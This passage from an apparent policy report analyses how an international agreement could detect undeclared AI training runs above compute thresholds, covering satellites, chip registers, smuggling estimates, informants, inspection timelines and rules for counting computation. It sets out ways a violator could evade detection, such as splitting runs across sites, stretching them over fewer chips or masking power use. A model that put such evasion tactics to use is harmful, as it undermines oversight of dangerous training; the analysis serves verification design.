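If the verifier can find every site with at least 10,000 H100s, it can enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP even against year-long runs. At 10^26, it would narrowly miss some year-long runs. At the European threshold of 10^25, it would find the site of the reference run but not a site running 800 chips for a year. At 10^24, it would miss even the site of a 29-day run. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. If it raised the smallest detectable site from 10,000 chips to 100,000, a month-long run could reach 10^26 FLOP without detection.

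Ordinary developers rarely train for a year, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. But a group that would be caught using a large site may have no faster option, so whoever designs a ban should assume longer runs than are common today.

Better hardware makes the problem harder too. If a new chip does twice as much computing per watt as an H100, a 10 MW site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents and finishes the reference run in about two weeks, while giving off the same heat and using the same amount of power. A detection threshold expressed in chips therefore needs updating with each hardware generation, even if the satellites work as well as before.

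### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting avoids the problem of recognising a building. The verifier adds up all the chips that manufacturers have produced and subtracts those it can account for:

largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips accounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's estimates, which attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies, 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners. (Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales figures.) They expect that a verifier could also trace many of those 3.36 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

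A million H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.5×10^25 FLOP a day. They would complete the reference run in seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. They would draw about 1,000 MW and be very hard to overlook at a single site, so a hidden stock of this size would more likely be spread over many sites, which may or may not work together.

Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, the category "Other" includes specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 MW of active data centres. It also includes research laboratories, firms that buy their own chips, and projects backed by non-US governments. Most of these owners would presumably register if the law required it.

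The traced chips are a bigger problem for the calculation than they appear, because nobody has counted them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data centre revenue. It divides that revenue between companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. This is a sensible way to estimate market shares, but it does not show where the chips are. A company could own as many chips as Epoch AI estimates and still keep some of them at an undeclared site.

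The errors are also large compared with the million chips the calculation is meant to limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the 90% intervals for most of its sales estimates span about a factor of two. The database does not subtract retired chips and leaves out smaller manufacturers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the researchers corrected the "Other" category, from which they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The mistake had inflated the category by around a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire hidden stock.

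As in nuclear accounting, the standard deviation of the count must be less than about a third of the loss that the verifier wants to detect reliably. To detect a million missing chips out of 20.2 million, the count must be accurate to 1.5%, which may be achievable with manufacturers' records and inspections. To detect 10,000 missing chips, it must be accurate to 0.015%, or one chip in about 6,600. This is easier than it would be for plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers and inspectors can count them exactly. But discrepancies from scrapped chips, chips in transit and clerical mistakes could easily exceed one in 6,600.

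The same percentage error also covers more chips every year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs. If the world's stock reached 60 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error would be 3 million.

An agreement could stop this growth in uncertainty by tracking every new chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could be added to the hidden stock. Scher and Thiergart would start the count from owners' declarations and physical inspections. Chips already hidden at the start would remain a danger for as long as they worked, normally several years.

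### What smuggling reveals about missing chips

The best evidence on how easily chips can go missing comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. If they were all in one place, that many H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in four to five days.

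The estimate combines two approaches. One adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, discounts those that may be false or may have failed, and scales up for unnoticed smuggling. This gives 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gives 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both intervals are very wide. The first runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

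Public allegations of chip diversion cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the diversions that Epoch AI lists. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or around 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalogue of its sites listed equipment equivalent to some 86,000. The gap of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, is large enough for eleven reference runs at once. It does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China. The case is still encouraging for chip accounting, because comparing imports with a site inventory exposed the gap.

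Small shipments are much harder to notice. Epoch AI's list includes one student with six chips and a merchant with 60. Reporters for the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* found dozens of sellers in China, many handling small quantities. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these data unreliable.

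Estimates of how much smuggling goes unnoticed are mostly guesses. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials detect 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share is close to 25%, today's controls fall far short of the 90% that a verifier might want. An international agreement could do better by requiring a register and inspections, neither of which exists for most chips now. But a verifier might face a state, rather than the private, profit-seeking smugglers that exporters and American investigators currently face.

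Smuggled chips are also not necessarily hidden from everyone. Selling them is legal within China, and if the Chinese government joined an agreement, it could order their owners to register them. The chips are missing only from the exporting side's records, and that side would have to decide whether China's declaration of them was complete.

Customs records provide an independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page summarises a comparison from September 2026, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Such comparisons cost little and can reveal a trade route that no single case would, but they don't show where the servers went after arrival. They also work only if at least one country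 records the trade honestly.

### Location checks and informants

A register shows where a chip should be, but somebody has to check that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. Inspectors can count the chips at each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, each chip can exchange messages with servers around the world to establish its rough location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server.

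The remote check could detect a chip's move to another continent, but not to a different building in the same city. It also relies on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracts the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect the chips to need better protection against tampering. Inspections could start immediately, but they can fail too. A $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

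Chips that stop replying also complicate detection, because some will have broken rather than been hidden. If 2% of 20 million chips broke down each year, 400,000 would stop replying for this reason, as many as it takes to run 40 reference runs at once. Owners would have to hand over broken chips or prove that they had destroyed them.

Informants can reveal a site that leaves no visible trace. Wasil and colleagues' model is the American programme that pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, three whistleblowers who had exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a settlement of $415 million. Fines funded that reward, but an international verifier would probably need its own fund, since a state that runs a secret site will not pay a fine for it. The verifier would also have to get informants and their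 families to safety.

Like satellites, informants are less effective against small sites. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 95%. With 30 people it is 26%, and with ten it is less than 10%. The real figures may be lower, because loyalty and fear affect whole groups and people's decisions are therefore not independent. Interviews with staff could raise the chance of a report, particularly if inspectors choose whom to interview.

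### What intelligence agencies might see

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents applies to researchers using public information and commercial satellite images. Governments also have their own satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that nobody can work out how small from public sources. Even specialists outside government have to guess, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, expresses hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible count of its own.

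Some of the agencies' methods probably have the same physical limits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the site, so intercepting the site's internet connection reveals little. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. The usefulness of human sources depends less on the size of a site, but an agency cannot promise in advance that it will have one in the right place.

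Secrecy also limits how far a verifier can rely on these abilities. A government may be confident that it would find a site with 1,000 chips, but it cannot prove this to its treaty partners without exposing its sources. For a month-long run, being able to find sites of 10,000 chips is enough to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but enforcing a limit of 10^24 requires finding sites of 1,000.

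## How quickly must an undeclared run be found?

Even a verifier that can find a 1,000-chip site gains little if the run there has ended and somebody has already moved the model elsewhere. How early the verifier must find a run depends on what it, or the states it reports to, would do in response.

### What the discovery is for

The verifier has to find a run early enough to stop it before it reaches a dangerous size. To stop it, inspectors have to switch off the chips and secure the intermediate versions of the model that developers save during training, because anyone who keeps one can continue the run on other chips.

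To keep a finished model from spreading, the verifier has to secure the weights before anyone copies them. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a gigabit connection. Copying can also go undetected, as Shavit warns, so the practical deadline for this purpose is the end of the run.

Detection can come later if the aim is to prepare a response. Other states can strengthen their computer networks or resume their own development after the run has ended, as long as they do so before the violator gains much from the model. Punishment allows the most time for detection, because a regulator can still fine a company a year later if the evidence survives. For known chips, that depends on how long owners must keep their logs.

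| Stage | Timing for the reference run | What discovery still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips and building the site | Months or years before | Blocking deliveries or monitoring the chips |
| Experiments and data preparation | Weeks or months before | Preventing the run |
| Main training run | Days 1–29 | Stopping it and securing unfinished versions |
| Further training | Days to months after | Limiting the model's final abilities |
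| Copying | Hours, once a usable version exists | Searching for copies, without knowing whether any are left |
| Use | From then on | Preparing defences, resuming rival development, punishing |

The stages before the run offer the most time for detection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to a project's lead time, so the largest projects should give the longest warning. But a violator that already owns the chips skips the purchasing stage, and 10,000 H100s is a small purchase by current standards.

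Experiments may also reveal a project. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies first use computation for trials at various scales, for generating data and for models they never release. A violator who follows an established method could probably skip much of this. Epoch AI allows for several months between the compute spending and a model's public release, but verifiers shouldn't count on that delay, since a state can start using a model internally on the day it is ready.

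### A time budget

Analysts have to check the first signal, inspectors have to reach the site and confirm what the chips are doing, and somebody has to decide on a response and carry it out, all before the run ends. The time these steps take must be subtracted from the time available to find the run.

Arms treaties show roughly how long access takes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team (one sent at short notice to a suspected site) reaches its border. The state then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter, and the inspection may last 84 hours. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required at least 32 hours' notice before inspectors arrived in the country. The IAEA's Additional Protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a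 site that inspectors are already visiting.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the illustrative budget below, the access and inspection times for a hidden site are the convention's maximums, and the other figures are assumptions. The known site already has inspectors, as the paper's draft treaty would require at first.

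| Step | Suspected hidden site (days) | Known site with resident inspectors (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the signal | 3 | 1 |
| Notice and access | 5 | 0 |
| Inspection | 3.5 | 1 |
| Decision | 3 | 1 |
| Switching off the chips | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15.5 | 4 |
| Left for detection in a 29-day run | 13.5 | 25 |

At a hidden site, more than half of the run would be over before anyone could stop it, even if the signal came on the first day. Political delay could easily make this worse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the approval of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The treaty also requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, but the clause sets no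 number of days for either step.

Real frontier runs have left more time for detection than the reference run does. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. A response time of 15.5 days would leave about 75 days to detect a 90-day run. But these developers were training the largest models they could, and a violator who only wants to pass a fixed threshold can finish much sooner on a modern site. A run of GPT-4's size would take 1.3 days using the whole data centre in Lee's calculation. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 such runs a month, or about one every three hours.

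No inspection procedure can be completed in three hours. Stopping a run at a large known site therefore requires either equipment that can interrupt the work automatically or a rule that keeps the chips from starting without permission.

### The daily chance of detection

A simple model connects these deadlines to the detection probability. If the verifier has the same chance d of noticing a run on each day, and the days are independent, the probability that it has found the run by day t is

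1 − (1 − d)^t

To have a 90% chance of finding the 29-day reference run before it ends, the verifier needs about a 7.6% chance of finding it each day. It would then find half of all such runs within nine days. To have the same 90% chance by the halfway point, it needs a daily chance of about 15%.

| Chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP | Length (days) | Daily chance for 90% by the end | Daily chance for 90% by halfway |
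|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 | 55% | 80% |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 | 7.6% | 15% |
| 1,000 H100s | 289 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If the response takes R days and the run takes T, the daily chance needed for an overall probability p is

d = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/(T − R))

With the budget above, the verifier needs a daily chance of detection of about 16% at a suspected hidden site and 9% at a known one. Cutting the response time at the hidden site from 15.5 days to four would therefore help about as much as nearly doubling the daily chance of detection. It could also be cheaper, because it requires agreed procedures rather than better sensors.

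Assuming a constant chance of discovery is only a rough approximation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 training runs, each lasting a day and hidden from a power meter by the most effective method they had found. Their test flagged 44% of the runs within an hour. If every run had the same chance of discovery each hour, it would have flagged 97% within six hours and virtually all within a day, but it flagged only 75% and 87%. Some runs were harder to find than others, and 25 of the 200 produced so little evidence that this test would probably never have flagged them.

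A verifier using only this test could not reach 90% against such an operator, however long it watched. It should therefore make separate estimates of the share of runs a method can ever find and how quickly it finds them. Only a different method can help with the runs that the first cannot find.

Concealment can also give the verifier more time. In experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the same strategy required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. If that held for the reference run, the run would take 56 days on the same chips instead of 29. An unrelated detection method with a 4% chance of finding the run each day would then find it 90% of the time instead of 69%. The 93% figure comes from a very small model, though, and might be lower for a large one.

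At known sites, sensors may well detect a run faster than institutions can respond to it. Kimpson and colleagues' method found every run within six hours when operators used a different form of concealment, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Nobody has tested the method on real data centres yet, but if it performs as well there, most of the available time will go to people checking the signal and deciding what to do.

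### Why a monthly check is too slow

Suppose inspectors visit a site every 30 days and always recognise a run, whether it is in progress or in the logs. A 29-day run that starts just after one visit ends a day before the next, so the inspectors are certain to find it, but only after the model has been trained.

Even a violator who doesn't schedule around inspections will usually finish a shorter run before the next one. A monthly inspection has only about a 10% chance of falling during a run on 100,000 H100s. Otherwise, inspectors arrive on average two weeks after the run ends. Shavit's sampling scheme has the same limit when its checking period is a month.

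Such a discovery is no longer a warning, as Daley remarks, but a fine can still deter the next violation, and a rival who learns that the model exists can begin to prepare. However, the verifier shouldn't count the discovery as a success if the agreement was meant to keep the model from being trained.

Shorter intervals help, but Daley calls for continuous or in-training attestation, in which the hardware produces verifiable records of its work during a run. He also calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as more inspections or a temporary loss of market access. In his example, the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. This would shorten the decision step in the time budget, where negotiations could otherwise last until the run is finished.

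### More chips or more time?

A violator who needs 10^25 FLOP can use many chips briefly or a few for a long time. A large site is easier to notice on any given day, but the verifier has fewer days to find it. The violator's safer choice depends on how fast the daily chance of detection falls as the site shrinks.

A violator could carry out the reference run on 1,000 H100s over 289 days instead of using 10,000. If a detection method has a 7.6% daily chance of finding the larger run and a tenth of that chance of finding the smaller one, the overall probability of detection is about 90% for both. If the daily chance for the smaller run is only a hundredth of that for the larger run, the overall probability drops to 20%. If it is a third, the violator is almost certain to be caught.

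Random sampling of known chips is close to the proportional case, so stretching out a run barely helps a violator evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite searches are much worse at finding small sites. A building that looks like a warehouse in one satellite image will probably still look like one months later, so a violator trying to evade satellites does better with fewer chips and more time.

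Informants, by contrast, are probably more likely to expose a run that uses fewer chips for longer. A site with a tenth of the chips is likely to need more than a tenth of the staff, and each of them has ten times as long to fall out with an employer or talk to a friend. A longer operation also leaves more payment records and supply orders.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that investigations and whistleblower rewards work better against longer operations, but that a faster operation of the same total size has more sites, costs more and is more visible. Rahman concludes that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would probably choose long runs. This seems right as long as verifiers search mainly by satellite. A verifier with good informants and an accurate chip register could make long runs the riskier choice.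 It would still need to monitor large sites quickly, because a three-day run gives informants almost no time to act.

### The longest run worth planning for

A run can't usefully last forever, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. A developer has a fixed deadline and must decide when to buy chips and start. If the computation that a developer can put to effective use grows at a continuous rate g per year, then a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline D achieves a total proportional to

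e^(g × S) × (D − S)

Waiting raises the first factor and shrinks the second. The product is largest when the run lasts

D − S = 1/g

Beyond a certain length, a training run achieves less than one that starts later with better hardware, better methods and a larger budget. The longest useful run lasts 1/g years, where g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware performance per dollar, training methods and budgets. If only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.32 a year, g is 0.28 and the longest useful run is 3.6 years. Including growth in methods and budgets shortens it considerably.

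| Estimate | Hardware | Methods | Budgets | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, hardware and methods | 1.32× | 1.7× | not counted | 1.2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all three | 1.32× | 1.7× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 1.35× | 3× | not counted | 8.6 months |
| Rahman, recent rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under a strict treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 740 days |

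Epoch AI left budgets out of its update because developers can probably add newly bought chips during a run, so they needn't wait for a larger budget before starting. Its estimate ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit around 2027. If training methods now improve tenfold a year, the central value used above for revising thresholds, the formula with Rahman's other rates gives only about three months, and the frontier runs on Epoch AI's list are already that long.

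The formula works better as an upper bound than as a description of what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared it with past runs and found their lengths consistent with all of its bounds except the shortest. The comparison did not support the underlying account of how researchers choose run lengths. According to a reply quoted in the same post, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The reply still defends a limit of roughly a year while progress stays fast.

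The formula and the commercial considerations matter less to a violator under a halt. It has no product launch to rush, and if the halt works, chips and methods will improve little while it waits. Rahman therefore recalculated the limit for a world under the draft treaty, using slower growth rates based on correspondence with Scher and colleagues. The result, 740 days, is an informed assumption rather than a measurement, but it has large consequences for a verifier.

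At recent rates of progress, the longest run worth planning for is 4.5 months, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,100 H100s in that time. Over 740 days, the same computation takes only about 390 H100s, which draw around 0.4 MW. A 0.3% chance of detection each day would then be enough to find the run 90% of the time, but satellites would have great difficulty achieving even that for so small a site. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need about 39 chips over the same period. A halt that slows research slows the fall in the dangerous amount of computation, but it also gives violators a reason to train for longer on fewer chips.

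### How much notice the law requires

A training run becomes undeclared when its developer misses the legal deadline for reporting it. Before then, a developer who has told nobody may still be complying with the law.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. If the developer first learns this on the day the reference run starts, the deadline is day 14, almost halfway through the run. If it plausibly learns this only when the total passes 10^25 FLOP, the deadline is day 43. On 100,000 H100s, even the day-14 deadline falls 11 days after the run has ended. In practice, a developer has to reserve chips in advance and should know the approximate total before starting, so the Commission could often argue for an earlier deadline, though it would have to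 show what the developer knew.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering large training runs planned for the next six months, which would often have given notice before training began. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it does not require notice of a training run.

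These periods suit a regulator that wants to know which models exist, but they are too long for one that wants to stop a run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a report with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation before any run above 10^22 FLOP starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can later order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Any unapproved run above that size is a violation from the start, so the verifier doesn't have to wait two weeks to find out whether a notification is coming.

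The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a version that relies on cloud companies. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would verify the notification before granting access to its chips. This would prevent many undeclared runs on rented chips, so there would be no need to detect them. It would not cover developers who own their data centres, where inspectors or the chips themselves would have to provide the check.

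## Which pieces of computation count as one run?

A cloud company that checks a developer's notification sees only the work on its own chips. If the developer also trains elsewhere, someone has to decide which pieces belong to the same run before comparing the total with a threshold. That decision depends on how the rule defines a run, so better sensors cannot resolve it.

Suppose five data centres each perform 3×10^24 FLOP of training on one model, which takes about 3,000 H100s per site for 29 days. The model's training then totals 1.5×10^25 FLOP, 50% more than the European threshold. Someone would have to report the run under a rule that adds up all the training that went into the model, but not under a rule that counts each site separately, because each site performed only 30% of the threshold amount.

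A rule could also total the computation for each owner of chips, each cloud customer who rents them, or each developer together with its affiliates (companies under the same control). The table gives the largest total under each rule in units of 10^24 FLOP, so any figure above 10 exceeds the threshold.

| Who owns and uses the five sites | By site | By chip owner | By cloud customer | By developer with affiliates | By model |
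|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm trains a model on its own sites | 3 | 15 | None | 15 | 15 |
| One firm rents from five cloud companies | 3 | 3 | 15 if the companies share records, otherwise 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Five subsidiaries of one firm each rent from a different cloud company | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Five independent firms or states train a model together on their own sites | 3 | 3 | None | 3 | 15 |
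| Five unrelated customers of one cloud company train five different models | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the total by model catches the run under every ownership arrangement. In the bottom row, nobody has broken a rule, but the cloud company's total is as high as it would be if somebody had.

### Sites, owners and customers

The site is the easiest unit to verify, because inspectors can count the chips in a building and meter its power. US order 14110 used the site as its unit for registration. A reportable cluster had to be in a single data centre, have a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s and, as Ansari notes, have a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. (The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule would have raised the network figure to 300 gigabits per second.) Five sites with 30,000 H100s each have a combined peak of 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s, but none would have been reportable,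 since each reaches only 3×10^19.

The same order applied its reporting threshold for training runs to each model, wherever the chips were. A developer using all five sites would still have had to report a run above 10^26 FLOP, but the government could not have told from the register of clusters who was able to carry out such a run.

Counting all the work done at a site, as well as its chips, also burdens the wrong people. A shared data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 10^25 FLOP in three days, even if hundreds of customers are running small jobs.

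Adding up compute by chip owner, which is roughly what Baker and colleagues propose, catches a firm that spreads a run across its own sites. It misses developers who rent from several companies, and it overcounts cloud companies even more than adding up by site does. A cloud company with a million H100s passes 10^25 FLOP every seven hours, mostly by running customers' jobs. Ownership is therefore a poor basis for identifying a run, though it is a good basis for a register of chips because sales records can confirm it.

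Cloud companies can add up each customer's use from records they already keep for billing. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a company would track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and set warnings at certain fractions of the legal threshold. This catches a customer who uses several of the company's sites, but does not cover work at other cloud companies or on the customer's own chips.

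In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) want cloud companies to pool these totals. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run, that each verifies its customers' identities, and that all of them report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports could use codes instead of customers' names. They admit that such reporting only partly exists, and they think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure.

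Even a complete total of each customer's computation would flag many innocent users. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s to run a finished model reaches 10^25 FLOP in 289 days without training anything. A high total is a good reason to ask the customer what the chips are doing, but it does not show a violation.

### Developers, models and time windows

Adding up the computation used by a developer and its affiliates catches a firm that works through subsidiaries, provided that the verifier knows who ultimately controls each company. California's SB 53 already combines affiliates when measuring revenue. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A similar rule for computation would miss runs split among independent partners, and it would wrongly catch a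 group of companies that trains four unrelated models with 3×10^24 FLOP each.

The model is the unit most closely tied to the danger, because its capability depends on all the training it has had, including the training of any earlier model it was built from. But that training may not have happened at one site, so to add it up the verifier needs records of where the model's weights and data came from, which inspecting a single site won't provide. A strict version of this rule would also burden small firms, because anyone who adapted a public model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have that whole amount counted in their total, however small the adaptation.

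Every unit except the model also needs a time window, because sites, owners and customers never stop computing. The window determines how much of a long run the verifier adds up. In a 30-day window, a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP shows up as only 8×10^23. A longer window catches slower runs but flags more steady users:

| Window | Average number of H100s that reaches 10^25 FLOP within it |
|---|---|
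| 30 days | 9,600 |
| One year | 800 |
| 18 months | 530 |

Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish within about 18 months. They would count detection as a success if it forced a violator to take three years or more, because the state of the art would have moved on by then. This reasoning makes sense while progress is fast, but it doesn't hold under a halt. Rahman put the longest run worth planning for under a halt at 740 days. If a run of 10^25 FLOP lasted that long at constant speed, any 18-month window would contain at most 7.4×10^24 FLOP.

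A verifier can use several units at once. It can apply the legal threshold to models, register chips by who controls them across all sites, and use customer totals to decide where to ask questions. The same computation then appears in several totals, which is harmless as long as nobody adds them together.

### What the European and Californian rules count

The European Union counts computation by model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model starts with its large pretraining run, and anything the developer later does to it counts as part of the same model. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

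Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including computation outside training itself. If a developer generates 100 examples with a model and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that helped only by teaching its staff something.

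Developers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer could therefore honestly report just under 10^25 FLOP for a model that used almost 1.3×10^25, so a verifier should not treat a model slightly over the threshold as proof of a violation. The five-site run, at 1.5×10^25 FLOP, would still be reportable, because its lowest permissible estimate is about 1.15×10^25.

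A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will stay below this level.

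The one-third rule keeps small firms from having to count the original developer's compute as their own, but it can leave a model above the threshold with no company obliged to notify. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2×10^24, for a total of 1.1×10^25. The second company's compute is only 22% of the first's, so under this test it has no duty to notify, and the first company never reached the threshold. If one company had done both, it would have had to notify. The Commission can still designate such a model directly.

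California's SB 53 also applies its threshold of 10^26 FLOP to the combined compute of the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. A developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and later adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore comes under the law. Unlike the European guidelines, the Californian definition does not mention generating training data.

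SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated later changes to a model differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A separate threshold is easier for developers to apply, but several smaller modifications could add up to a large change without any of them reaching it. SB 53 avoids this by using a running total. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the state must also review SB 53's definition every year, so the definition can change as training does.

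### Failed runs, merged models and teachers

Erben and colleagues propose a simpler test than the European Commission's. A piece of computation counts only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, because estimates of the whole run are no more accurate than that. In one example, a step that trained a model on preferred answers took about 5×10^20 FLOP, while the model's total was around 4×10^25.

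The two sets of rules agree on many cases but differ on some that could decide whether a model crosses the threshold:

| Computation | Counts under the Commission's guidelines | Counts under the proposal by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | No | No |
| Generating reusable training data | Yes, unless the data are public | No |
| Training a teacher model | No | No |
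| Models merged into one | Yes, all of them | Yes, with any shared ancestor counted once |
| Existing models used as parts of a larger one | Yes, all of them | Only the largest |

If a run crashes and resumes from a saved version, the earlier work counts, because the final model builds on it. If the developer starts again from nothing, only the second attempt counts. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 6×10^24 FLOP and completes another with 8×10^24. The model stays below the European threshold, although the chips have performed 1.4×10^25 FLOP. A verifier that measures chip use will see the larger figure and has to find out whether the developer really discarded the first attempt. Developers should therefore keep records of abandoned runs, even though the law does not count them.

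**Merged models.** Developers can average the parameters of several models to combine their strengths. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each for another 2×10^24 FLOP and merges them. Counting only the largest model gives 8×10^24 FLOP, and adding up the full training compute of all three gives 2.4×10^25. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, which gives 1.2×10^25. This seems the most sensible figure because it counts all the training that went into the merged model without counting any of it twice. Erben and colleagues warn that it may still overstate the model's capability, since merging brings diminishing returns.

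Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer uses existing models as the starting parts of a larger one. Under their rule, ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, while under the European Commission's guidelines they would count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could let developers hide computation and say that regulators may have to reconsider it if that happens. The Commission's rule is safer for finding undeclared runs. If each of the five sites trained a separate model and the developer then combined them, the lenient rule would count 3×10^24 FLOP.

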